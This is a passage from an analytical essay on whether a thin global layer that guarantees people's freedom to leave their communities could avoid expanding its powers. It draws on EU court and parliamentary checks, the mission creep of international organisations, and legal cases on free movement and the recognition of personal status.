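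Denmark asked the Court of Justice to annul the whole directive. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou agreed with Denmark in January 2025, because he thought the exclusion covered any law whose object was to regulate pay, however loosely worded. On 11 November 2025 the Court held that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in setting pay (*The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive*, press release, 2025). The judges reasoned that if it covered everything that affected pay, the EU's power over working conditions would mean little. They struck out the list of four factors and a rule that stopped automatically indexed minimum wages from falling, but upheld the rest of the directive.

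Denmark, the Advocate General and the Court all applied the "direct interference" test. The Advocate General thought the whole directive failed it, some scholars thought the whole directive passed, and the Court held that only part of it failed. Hurst finds that the judgment gives only limited guidance for future cases. For example, the Court treated the four factors as direct interference, even though they were meant only to guide governments, which could decide how much weight to give each one.

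The exclusion had some effect. The drafters stated that no country had to introduce a statutory minimum wage, and the EU still cannot set one. But the exclusion covers much less than the word "pay" suggests. The ban on harmonising health laws proved similarly narrow after the tobacco advertising case, and *Lopez* and the 2012 health insurance ruling put only small areas beyond Congress's commerce power. A thin global layer whose charter excluded education might still require every community to publish criteria for its schools and report on them each year.

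### Warnings from parliaments

Since 2009 the European Commission has had to send most draft laws to the national parliaments, which have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each country's parliament has two votes. If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for some laws on policing and criminal justice, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the proposal. It may keep the proposal if it gives reasons. If objections reach a majority, they trigger an "orange card", which makes it easier for the governments or the European Parliament to reject the proposal.

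The European Parliament's 2025 resolution *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* counts three yellow cards and no orange ones. In 2012 national parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, saying that it lacked political support but did not breach subsidiarity. In 2013 they objected to a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept that proposal, and twenty countries eventually went ahead without the others.

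The third card, in 2016, concerned the pay of workers whom firms send temporarily to other EU countries. Parliaments objected in Denmark and in ten central and eastern European countries, whose firms competed on lower wages. Richer countries stood to gain from the rule, and most of their parliaments did not object. The Commission kept the proposal, which became law in 2018. The case resembled the game in which the centre takes from A and pays B and C.

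The European Parliament's resolution suggests that there are so few cards because national parliaments have too little time and know too little about EU law-making. It denies that they lack interest. It also notes that each parliament that stays silent makes the threshold harder for the others to reach. Another possible reason is that the system works so well that the Commission avoids provoking the national parliaments. But the European Parliament found little evidence that their objections lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly, and the Court found no breach in the only two cases that reached it through this system.

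National parliaments may simply prefer methods other than subsidiarity objections. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records 252 opinions from national parliaments that year, only 14 of which alleged a breach of subsidiarity. It also says that several parliaments want to influence policy earlier. The Commission has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the figures for 2025 are consistent with it. IPEX (2026), the parliaments' platform for exchanging documents, lists one subsidiarity objection from Spain's parliament that year and 73 files of ordinary dialogue.

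A more basic reason is that most governments control a majority in their own parliament, which is unlikely to object to a law its ministers support in Brussels, however much time it has. National parliaments have nevertheless asked for ten weeks and a threshold of a quarter. *Agence Europe* reports that the Commission thinks lowering the threshold would require treaty change. In October 2026 the leaders of Germany, Italy and Belgium proposed an "emergency brake" that would let countries suspend burdensome new EU rules, according to Kommersant's *Германия, Италия и Бельгия предложили «стоп-кран» для новых норм ЕС* (2026). That would be much stronger than a yellow card, because a government would not need parliaments in other countries to object too.

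American states rely on a different political check, their voters' influence over Congress. In *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent* (2001), Bednar doubts that this works. Politicians win votes by providing what people ask for, whichever level of government is responsible, and voters cannot keep track of a complicated division of powers. State governments sometimes even support federal encroachment. Politicians who resist it usually do so because of the policy at hand, so in her view they protect the states mostly by luck.

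### Rival judges

Bednar prefers courts, but a court that belongs to the centre may be a weak check on it. A member state's court is an alternative. In 1993 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the Maastricht Treaty, but warned that EU acts beyond the powers Germany had conferred would not be binding in Germany, and claimed the right to decide which acts those were. The EU's Court of Justice claims the same right, and neither court accepts the other's authority as final.

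The German judges used this power cautiously. In 2010 they said they would act only against a manifest breach that shifted power significantly, and only after asking the Court of Justice for its view. They first found such a breach on 5 May 2020. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, under its PSPP programme, and the Court of Justice had approved it. By seven votes to one, the German judges called that court's reasoning incomprehensible. They gave the bank three months to show that it had weighed the programme's side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. Otherwise Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

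The European Central Bank never stopped its purchases. It supplied documents, and the German government and parliament said they were satisfied. The Commission then began proceedings against Germany, but dropped them in December 2021 after the government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repetition.

National judges have achieved more by threatening to disobey the Court of Justice than German judges did by finding a breach. National judges' concern for constitutional rights encouraged the Court of Justice to develop its own protection of rights. In 2015 it told Italian judges to set aside time limits that were letting people escape prosecution for serious tax fraud. Italy's Constitutional Court objected that this could punish people under rules that had not applied when they acted, and hinted that it might refuse. In 2017 the Court of Justice gave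 way on that point.

A rival judge is only as trustworthy as the member that appoints it. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its allies, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The government was then defending judicial changes that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against. Under a thin global layer, a community that wanted to stop its people from leaving would have a strong reason to appoint judges who thought the exit guarantee did not apply there.

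### Vetoes and opt-outs

A veto lets a single member block a change. EU tax laws still require unanimity, which is one major reason members set their own income tax rates. But governments can trade a veto away. Hungary blocked a minimum tax on large companies for months in 2022, then accepted it in December as part of a deal that also covered its EU funds. Unanimity also protects powers the centre has already gained, because a single member can block their return to member governments.

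Before the Civil War, the United States kept a "balance rule" between slave and free states, which effectively gave the South a collective veto in the Senate over attacks on slavery (*American Civil War Project*). Congress renewed the arrangement in 1820 and 1850 but could not agree on a further compromise in 1861. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. The balance rule held for decades partly because anyone could count the states on each side. It also kept millions of people enslaved, so a durable limit on central power is not always a good one.

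An opt-out lets one member stay out of a shared policy while the others go ahead. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it the next year, after Denmark had obtained exemptions from the single currency, common defence and parts of justice policy. They voted to keep the currency exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they voted to give up the defence exemption, which transferred power openly. Denmark still ties its currency closely to the euro, so it makes little use of its legal right to run its own monetary policy.

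Opt-outs from vaguer subjects are easier to get around. In the 1990s the United Kingdom stayed out of an agreement on social policy. The other governments then passed a limit on working hours as a health and safety measure, which the main treaty let them pass by majority vote. The United Kingdom challenged the law and lost on nearly every point in 1996.

### The right to withdraw

A member that can leave the union should be harder to exploit. De Figueiredo and Weingast show this with a model in which each member pays the centre 1 a year. Suppose that each unit the centre spends on common goods is worth 2 to the members, and that each year counts for 0.9 of the one before. If withdrawal is free, a member will stay as long as the centre spends at least half of each payment on the members, and the centre can keep the rest. If withdrawal costs as much as four yearly payments, the least the member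 will tolerate is:

(1 − 4 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.3

The centre can then keep 0.7 of each payment instead of 0.5, and it can take the most from the members who would find it hardest to leave. In the model, the powers that make the centre more useful, such as a common army, also tend to make leaving harder.

American states cannot withdraw on their own. After a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that Texas had never legally left the United States, because the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". The Court said a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

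The EU has had an explicit right of withdrawal since 2009. To persuade British voters to stay in the 2016 referendum, the other governments agreed to exempt the United Kingdom from "ever closer union" and to let national parliaments with more than 55 per cent of the votes block a draft law. This "red card" would have been much stronger than the yellow card, but the package lapsed when the British voted to leave.

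Withdrawal ended the EU's authority over Great Britain, although Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. It did not limit the EU's authority over the remaining members. In July 2020, less than six months after Britain left, the other 27 governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion jointly to recover from the pandemic, a step the United Kingdom would probably have resisted. When a member leaves, the others lose an opponent of central power. A right to withdraw may deter a centre from provoking a member too far, but leaving is too drastic a response to a single directive on wages.

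### Slowing growth and stopping it

Denmark's exemption from the euro has lasted more than thirty years, but its challenge to the EU's minimum-wage directive, which relied on the treaty's exclusion of pay from EU powers, mostly failed. The exemption is easy to check, since a country either uses the euro or does not, and it stays unless Danish voters decide to give it up. The exclusion of pay depends on the meaning of "direct interference", which the EU's own court decides, and the directive stays in force unless that court annuls it.

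Most of the limits that have stopped central power from growing in a particular field, at least for a time, work like the euro exemption. One member, or one firm bloc, can use them without recruiting others, and nothing changes until it agrees. Limits that need many parliaments to object at once, or judges to decide what a vague word forbids, have mainly slowed the centre down or changed how it words its laws. Even the strongest limits fail when those who can use them want the centre to grow, as European governments often did in the 1970s.

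The founders of a thin global layer could give each community a veto over new tasks and make new powers expire unless every community renewed them. But they could not let communities opt out of the exit guarantee, because that would undermine it, as would a right to withdraw. The layer could not give up this task, and its powers would be hardest to contain here because someone outside the communities would have to decide what the guarantee required.

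## Do narrow international bodies outgrow their mandates?

A thin global layer might look more like the Universal Postal Union than the United States. Governments create international organisations by treaty, usually for a stated purpose, and keep their own taxes, police and armies. Some of these organisations have done roughly the same job for generations, while others now do things their founders would not have recognised.

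### Officials who redefine the task

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) finds that many international bodies don't do what their creators intended. It draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucrats gain power from expertise and from seeming to apply impersonal rules. Officials with no soldiers and little money can still decide how to classify a problem, and the classification often implies who should solve it.

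Their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), develops this argument through three cases, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments set up the IMF in 1944 to steady exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency. Its economists came to attribute such shortages to government budgets and bank credit at home, so the IMF attached conditions on both to its loans. When a programme failed, the staff tended to look for deeper domestic causes, which gave them more to advise on.

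The UN refugee agency is another case, and the closest existing thing to a body that protects exit. It began work in 1951 with a three-year mandate, a budget of about $300,000 and a definition of refugees tied to events before that year. Governments removed the date limit openly, in a 1967 protocol, but other growth was less explicit. For example, the agency now also helps people who have fled their homes without leaving their country.

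The UN refugee agency may help refugees return home only if they go voluntarily. Barnett and Finnemore argue that its officials loosened this rule from the 1980s, as host governments grew tired of refugees. When Rohingya refugees returned from Bangladesh to Burma in the mid-1990s, officials responsible for protecting them also helped decide when they should return, and gave their own view of conditions in Burma more weight than the refugees' wishes.

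Officials can also move into moral subjects far from their original work. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*, a study of international standards on bioethics, argues that secretariats can enter a field beyond both their mandate and their expertise by bringing in outside experts. The legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair contends that mission creep has let international bodies reshape states and societies on a broadly Western, liberal model. Communities that joined a global layer to live by other values would have reason to worry about that.

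But officials cannot expand a body's work however they like. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 bodies between 2007 and 2024 to see what their staff worked on. Bodies expanded into climate change and AI only when their most powerful member treated the issue as a priority. Those dominated by the United States cut back on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. In interviews, senior officials said they anticipated what their most powerful member would want more than they followed its orders.

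The IMF's staff sometimes go further than the US government likes. Officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump complained about the IMF's work on climate, and in 2025 the US Treasury Secretary said "we must make the IMF the IMF again". A former IMF leader told Liu that the mandate had never changed, only the view of which problems mattered to the wider economy. Since almost everything matters to the economy, that limit resembles the "substantial effects" test for Congress's commerce power. If Liu is right, the main danger for a thin global layer is that its staff would serve its largest funder, more than that they would seek power for themselves.

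### Open-ended and specific contracts

In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Hooghe, Lenz and Marks start from the founding treaty rather than the staff. No treaty can cover every future event, but some are much less complete than others. The phrase "an ever closer union" in the EU's treaties leaves members to work out later what they have agreed to do. An agreement on whaling or customs paperwork can be far more specific.

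One argument is that governments accept an open-ended contract only with peoples they feel they understand. General-purpose bodies therefore tend to be small and regional, with a median of ten members. Task-specific bodies have a median of 110, because countries with little in common can still cooperate on a well-defined problem.

To test this, Hooghe and colleagues followed 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 and recorded which of 25 policy fields each was responsible for. The difference was large:

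| | General-purpose bodies | Task-specific bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the dataset | 32 | 44 |
| Policy fields added, from founding to 2010 | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Average gain per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |

At those rates a general-purpose body takes on a new field about every five years, and a task-specific body about every 45.

This is the best evidence that a thin global layer could stay thin. Its members would have even less in common than today's countries, so the theory predicts that they would insist on a precise contract. The UN, the organisation that most resembles a world authority, is an exception. Hooghe and colleagues report in the book's *Online appendix* (2019) that it fits their model worst. Given how diverse its members are, the model gives it about a 13 per cent chance of having an open-ended contract, yet it has one.

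The figures may also understate how much narrow bodies expand. The researchers reclassified each contract every year, so a task-specific body whose members rewrote its purpose in broader terms could move into the other group, leaving the more stable ones behind. They also measured formal responsibilities, which can stay the same while a body's work changes. Liu points out that UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has not changed since its founding, although the share of its job advertisements concerned with education has fallen.

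A mandate with a single task can still be an incomplete contract. "Protect people's freedom to leave" has one purpose, but it does not specify what happens to a leaver's debts or children.

### The World Bank

The World Bank opened in 1946 to finance post-war reconstruction and then development in poorer countries. At first it lent mainly for infrastructure such as roads, ports and power plants. Under its charter, the Bank may not interfere in members' politics, and "only economic considerations" may guide its officials' decisions.

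That clause proved easy to satisfy. Economists found that countries with better schooling and slower population growth tended to develop faster, so the Bank could treat social goals as inputs to growth. In 1973 its president, Robert McNamara, committed it to ending extreme rural poverty. In the 1980s it lent money in return for economic reforms, and by 2000 it was also working on corruption, AIDS, biodiversity and reconstruction in the Balkans. Bank staff promoted girls' schooling in Pakistan by arguing that it offered the highest economic returns. They may have been right, and the argument probably caused less offence than an appeal to equality would have. But by making it, a foreign lender took a side in a moral dispute without having to say so.

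The Bank has since taken sides more openly. In August 2023 it stopped new public lending to Uganda after the country passed a law that punished some homosexual acts with death. It resumed lending in 2025, with measures meant to protect people from discrimination in its projects. Uganda kept the law and had always been free to refuse the money. The pressure came from the money a government stood to lose, as it did with the American grants used to raise the drinking age.

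People outside the Bank's staff drove much of this growth. Member governments, charities and campaigners each wanted the Bank to take up their cause, and each new programme gained supporters who resisted cutting it.

### Threats to the peace

The UN Security Council has more formal power than any other international body. Under the UN Charter of 1945, it may impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a "threat to the peace". The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for these enforcement measures. The main limit on the Council is the phrase "threat to the peace", which the drafters did not define and the Council itself interprets.

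The UN's founders mostly had wars between countries in mind when they empowered the Security Council to respond to any "threat to the peace". In 1966 the Council applied the phrase to white minority rule in Southern Rhodesia. In 1992 it held that the scale of human suffering in Somalia's civil war was itself such a threat, and authorised troops to protect aid deliveries. In 1994 it authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president. In 2001 it required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, which looks much like legislation. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

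Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a finding. In December 2021 Russia blocked a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security matter, although twelve of the fifteen members supported it. The veto has kept the Council from acting against the permanent members or their close allies, but its powers over other states extend as far as those five allow.

Courts have been a weaker check. In 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because he had not had a proper chance to answer the accusation. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests to come off the list. A court outside the Council's control had got it to change its procedures, much as national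 judges had made the EU take rights seriously.

### A living instrument

The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its one task is to enforce a convention that governments signed in 1950.

In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing island of about 60,000 people, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assault. The island's parliament and most of its public supported birching. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Strasbourg judges called the European Convention on Human Rights "a living instrument" that they had to interpret in light of present-day conditions. Birching was by then very unusual in Europe, and they found it degrading. Almost nobody now regrets the result, but the court applied the standards of neighbouring countries to a small community with an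 unusual moral view.

The same approach led the judges to rule against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men in 1981 and to require legal recognition for transgender people in 2002. They have sometimes declined to go further, as in 1986, when they refused to read a right to divorce into the Convention because its drafters had deliberately left it out.

Governments eventually pushed back. Protocol 15, which they agreed in 2013, added a sentence to the Convention's preamble saying that states have the primary responsibility for securing rights and enjoy a "margin of appreciation", or some latitude in how they do it. Every member had to ratify the protocol, which took until 2021. It mostly restated the Court's own case law, since the judges had been using both ideas for decades.

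The dispute then moved to migration. In May 2025 Italy and Denmark published an open letter, backed by seven other EU countries, complaining that the Court put too many limits on whom they could expel, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure* recounts. A year later all 46 governments adopted a declaration in Chişinău, Moldova. In it they affirm the Court's independence, but say the Court should need good reasons to override a state's decision to expel someone whose family life is at stake. They also ask the Court to consider present-day conditions. Solicitors Journal's *The Chişinău Political Declaration* notes that this phrase usually serves to widen rights. Here the governments used it to try to restrain the Court.

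Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, observes that the declaration does not, strictly speaking, change the law, and that it matters because it tries to influence interpretation. It is too early to say whether it has. Governments seem to have found it much easier to put pressure on the judges than to amend the Convention.

### Letters and reactors

Before 1874, a letter crossing Europe might pass through several countries, each with its own charge. That year, twenty-two countries agreed to treat their territories as one for postal purposes and to let each other's mail through. The Universal Postal Union, which came out of that treaty, now has 192 members. Its work has expanded to include parcels, money transfers and payments between postal services, but all of this is still recognisably postal work.

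The Universal Postal Union's convention guarantees the mail's passage but lets the destination country ban articles it considers unacceptable, which leaves one kind of moral question to the members. Even so, the members expelled South Africa in 1979 over apartheid. Governments found the Union a convenient place to punish one of their number, though no text had changed and no official had seized power.

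Members of the Universal Postal Union have settled serious disputes without enlarging its mandate. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, because the Union's payment rules made it cheap to post small parcels from China to America. The threat was credible because withdrawal would have hurt everyone. The next year members agreed to let countries set more of their own rates, and the United States stayed.

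The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It has kept to nuclear matters, though its inspections have become more intrusive, mostly through explicit agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had been running a secret programme, partly at sites they had been visiting, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access. Countries can choose whether to sign it, and some, including Brazil and Egypt, have long declined.

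This restraint also makes the IAEA weak, because it can only report an uncooperative country to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### A court that one member could switch off

When governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they gave it an unusually strong court. Its seven-member Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes, and the body's rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, voted to reject them. The treaty barred rulings from adding to members' rights and obligations.

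American officials came to believe that the judges on the WTO's Appellate Body were exceeding their mandate. The sharpest dispute was over anti-dumping duties, which countries may charge on imports sold below their normal price. When US officials calculated how far an exporter had undercut that price, they counted the full shortfall on sales below it but treated the excess on sales above it as zero, which raised the duty. The treaty did not mention this practice, and it required judges to accept a government's interpretation if the text allowed more than one. The Appellate Body still ruled against the practice repeatedly.

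The United States' complaint had some merit, although many other governments thought the judges had read the treaty correctly and the United States had an obvious interest in saying otherwise. Members also had no practical way to overrule the judges. They could adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they preferred to decide everything by consensus.

Appointments also required consensus, so one country could block them. The United States did so from 2017, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a new case. It has had no judges since late 2020. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again and referred to 56 examples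 of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

Lower panels still hear cases. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American duties, including a 25 per cent duty on most Brazilian goods. But a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Some members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that members still disagree about what needs reform, and that talks in Yaoundé in March produced no meaningful outcome.

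The EU's Court of Justice has avoided this partly because of a clause in its statute. Every government must also agree to the appointment of its judges, but a judge whose term runs out stays until a successor takes over, so blocking appointments achieves little. The founders of a global layer would have to choose between these rules. The WTO's rule would let the community most hostile to exit close the court that protects exit, while the EU's rule would leave communities with no easy way to stop a court that had gone too far.

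### What the narrow bodies lack

None of these organisations can tax people, command its own army or issue rulings that every national court must apply directly, as courts in EU countries must apply EU law. So lacking these federal powers cannot by itself explain why some stayed narrow. The bodies that grew had partial substitutes for those powers.

| Body | Money | Force | Rulings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
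| World Bank | Lends large sums that it raises mostly by selling bonds | None | None | Broad growth |
| Security Council | Relies on members | Can authorise members to use it | Decisions bind all UN members | Wider reading of its task |
| European Court of Human Rights | Relies on members | None | Hears individuals; states must comply | Wider reading, then pressure from states |
| Universal Postal Union | Relies mainly on members | None | Arbitration between members | Narrow |
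| IAEA | Relies on members | None | Can report a country to the Security Council | Narrow subject, deeper inspections |
| WTO Appellate Body | Relied on members | None, but winners could retaliate | Bound governments until 2019 | Disabled |

Six cases cannot prove the pattern, but it fits what happened in federations, where grants and courts did much of the work.

A body able to protect exit would probably need at least some of these. The Postal Union works because a country that stopped delivering foreign letters could expect others to stop delivering its own. Exit has no such reciprocity, because a community that stops its members from leaving keeps the people it wanted to keep and loses nothing when its neighbours let theirs go.

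The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is an existing test of a legal guarantee without force behind it. It says that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". North Korea joined in 1981 and tried to withdraw in 1997, but the UN replied that the Covenant did not allow withdrawal, so North Korea remains a party on paper. The guarantee has stayed thin and has done almost nothing for the people North Korea punishes for trying to leave.

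Economic pressure can sometimes replace force. From 1975 the United States tied normal trade terms for most communist countries to freedom of emigration. When Romania ordered emigrants to repay the cost of their education in 1982, the threat of losing those terms persuaded it to drop the charge. Such pressure works only on governments that want to trade, and whoever controls the benefit can attach other conditions to it, as happened with Uganda.

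Exit also needs a judge who can hear one person's complaint against a community. Governments seldom give a narrow body that much independence. Hooghe and Marks (2014) note that governments tend to decide jointly in task-specific bodies, often by majority vote, while independent institutions have more authority in general-purpose bodies. If the communities' leaders jointly decided whether someone was free to leave, those who restricted exit could vote to protect one another.

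The founders could copy the IAEA by dividing the work between two bodies. One would inspect communities and report any that stopped people from leaving, and the other would decide how to respond. The inspectors' mandate might well stay narrow for decades. The second body would have the power to coerce, and it would have to decide when a blocked exit was serious enough to justify coercion, much as the Security Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace.

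## Does guaranteeing exit draw the centre into moral questions?

However the founders divided the work of inspecting and responding, somebody would have to decide when a community had blocked a person's exit. Locked gates are an easy case. It is harder to judge a community that lets a woman go but keeps her savings, ignores her new marriage or refuses to let her take her daughter. A body that ruled on these complaints would be ruling on property, marriage and parenthood, and the wish to settle such things for themselves is largely why people would found separate communities.

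### UniGov's five powers

Alexander's essay is a useful test case because its central body grows while he is still describing it. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the wizard begins by offering little more than directions and a free ship. By the end of the same section, UniGov has five powers:

| Power | What UniGov does | Does exit require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing war | Runs a joint military that stops invasions | No. It protects communities from one another |
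| Curbing externalities, or costs that fall on others | Stops a community's carbon emissions, for example, if they threaten the rest | No. It protects outsiders from harm |
| Blocking unwanted media | Stops communities from broadcasting to those that do not want to listen | No, and it can make exit harder |
| Protecting children | Enforces strict child-rearing laws and teaches every child a compulsory class | Yes, if children are to have a real choice |
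| Taxing movers | Charges people who benefit from one community's schools and then leave to avoid its taxes | No. It makes leaving more expensive |

UniGov would need the first two powers even if nobody wanted to move. The second is much vaguer than the first. Alexander's example is carbon, but he also points out how easily people describe conduct they dislike as an indirect harm to society. He warns that a government which acts on such claims revives the old conflicts over how everyone should live. UniGov would have to decide which harms between communities were real enough to count, much as American judges had to decide which effects on commerce were "substantial", and they found that difficult.

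The media power conflicts with the class. UniGov would help a conservative Christian community keep out every foreign film, then send in a teacher to tell its children about the other communities, give them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and direct them to the nearest UniGov official. Someone would have to decide what the class teaches. Alexander has a good reason for including it, since an abused child may not know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray the family. But the class is the only one of UniGov's five powers that exit requires, and it reaches further into a community's moral life than the other four.

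The exit tax is meant to be fair to communities that spend heavily on schools. Romania's 1982 education charge on emigrants followed similar reasoning. Alexander notices that the tax might make a lesbian subsidise the community that oppressed her, so he suggests that she pay UniGov instead. She would still owe the same amount, and UniGov would earn money when people leave. Alexander aims the tax at "malicious" moves, so UniGov officials would also have to judge people's motives.

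Guaranteeing exit therefore explains less of UniGov's growth than one might expect. Most of it comes from worries about war, pollution, culture and free-riding, and founders who cared only about exit could leave out the media power and the tax. They would still need a place that admits anyone, like the capital UniGov runs, because most of the communities may turn newcomers away and a right to leave is of little use to someone with nowhere to go.

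### When does a cost become an obstacle?

The US Constitution never states a general right to move between states, and judges have worked out what it includes case by case. In December 1939 Fred Edwards drove from California to Texas to fetch his wife's unemployed brother, Frank Duncan, who had about $20 when they set out but had run out of money by the time they reached California. The state prosecuted Edwards for knowingly bringing in a poor non-resident. In *Edwards v. California* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. The ruling required California only to let Duncan in.

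Vivian Thompson, who was nineteen and pregnant with her second child, moved from Massachusetts to Connecticut in 1966 to live with her mother. Connecticut let her move there but refused her welfare payments until she had lived in the state for a year. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such waiting periods penalised people for moving, and that a state needed a compelling reason to impose one. Congress had allowed the waiting periods, but the majority said Congress could not authorise states to break the Constitution.

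California later tried a milder rule. For their first year, new residents would receive only what their previous state would have paid, so a family of three from Louisiana would get $190 a month instead of $641. The Court rejected this by seven votes to two in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999). It held that newcomers had a right to the same treatment as other residents, so it no longer mattered whether the rule discouraged anyone from coming. Over 58 years, the right to enter another state had expanded to include equal welfare benefits there.

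The justices never told a state how generous to be, and a state that gave its existing residents no benefits didn't have to give newcomers any. But they did have to rank the things people lose by moving. In 1974 they held that an Arizona county could not make new residents wait a year for free non-emergency hospital care. The next year they let Iowa make new residents wait a year for a divorce, though a woman who had moved to get away from her husband might have thought the divorce more important than the hospital care.

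These cases concern the state a person moves to. Under a thin global layer, more disputes would probably concern the community a person leaves. The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) is closer to that situation. A Manitoba colony of Hutterites, Christians who own everything in common, expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets. A majority of Canada's Supreme Court refused, because the members had agreed that all property belonged to the colony. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion included freedom to change religion, and that a church could not use its property rules to take that freedom away.

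Both views are reasonable. Someone who has worked for a colony for forty years and would leave with nothing may not feel free to go, even though they are. But if a central court adopted Pigeon's view, every commune would have to keep something like a pension account for each member, which would reintroduce a little private property among people who reject it.

Ignorance can also stop people from leaving. From 1983, Ireland's constitution protected the life of the unborn, and an anti-abortion group sued Stephen Grogan and fourteen other officers of student associations for giving out the details of British abortion clinics. The case went to the European Court of Justice, where the group argued that abortion was too immoral to count as a service under the treaty. The judges said they should not overrule legislatures that had made abortion legal, so it was a service like other medical treatment.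 But the court's 1991 judgment in *Grogan* still let Ireland ban the students' information, because the clinics had no part in distributing it.

The Court avoided the moral question only because the clinics had not paid for the leaflets. Otherwise, it would probably have had to decide whether Ireland's reasons for keeping women uninformed were good enough.

### What status travels with a person?

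People who move may be married, divorced, in debt or wanted for a crime, and their old and new communities may disagree about the legal consequences. In *Coman* (2018), a man with Romanian and American citizenship had married an American man in Belgium and wanted to live with him in Romania, which does not recognise same-sex marriage. The Court of Justice held that Romania had to treat the husband as a spouse, but only for the purpose of letting him live there.

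Luku (2026), in *C-713/23 Wojewoda Mazowiecki judgment*, traces how recognition spread from there. In 2021 the Court told Bulgaria to recognise two women as the mothers of a girl born in Spain, again only so that the family could move freely. In 2024 it required Romania to record on a man's birth certificate the new name and gender he had acquired in the United Kingdom, and this time it did not limit the recognition to free movement.

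The next case concerned Jakub Cupriak-Trojan and Mateusz Trojan, who married in Berlin in 2018 and asked the Warsaw registry office to enter their marriage in the Polish register. Both were Polish citizens, so unlike the husband in *Coman* they could live in Poland whether or not it recognised them as a couple, but they faced more everyday difficulties. De Capitani (2026) recounts in *The “Wojewoda Mazowiecki” ruling* that one of them had gone without public health insurance while unemployed, and that officials had refused to update his surname in the land register for one of his properties.

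On 25 November 2025 the judges ruled for the couple. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-713/23* (2025), sets out the argument:

1. Members decide their own marriage law, but they must respect EU law when they do so.

2. EU citizens may live in another member state and lead a normal family life there. They may also continue that family life when they return home.

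3. A couple who have to live as unmarried people at home face serious inconvenience in their private lives, at work and in dealing with officials. The refusal to recognise their marriage therefore infringes their freedom to move.

4. It also infringes their right to respect for private and family life.

5. Poland does not have to let same-sex couples marry in Poland, so recognising a German marriage does not threaten its national identity.

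The third step has no obvious limit. Almost any law less favourable at home than abroad could inconvenience someone who returns, and judges have to decide which inconveniences matter. Once they had found an obstacle to movement, they could apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as they later did against Hungary. In Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Providing Ammo in the ECtHR Rainbow Fight* (2025), Matti Warnez welcomes the outcome but describes free movement as a "hook" the Court used to claim jurisdiction. He adds that the ruling does nothing for Polish couples who never move.

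The Charter leaves the right to marry to national laws, and COMECE (2025), which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, argued that the ruling appeared to go beyond the EU's powers. The Court's answer, the fifth step, is that Poland keeps its own definition of marriage. That is true for weddings performed in Poland, but less true overall now that Polish officials must treat some marriages outside that definition as valid.

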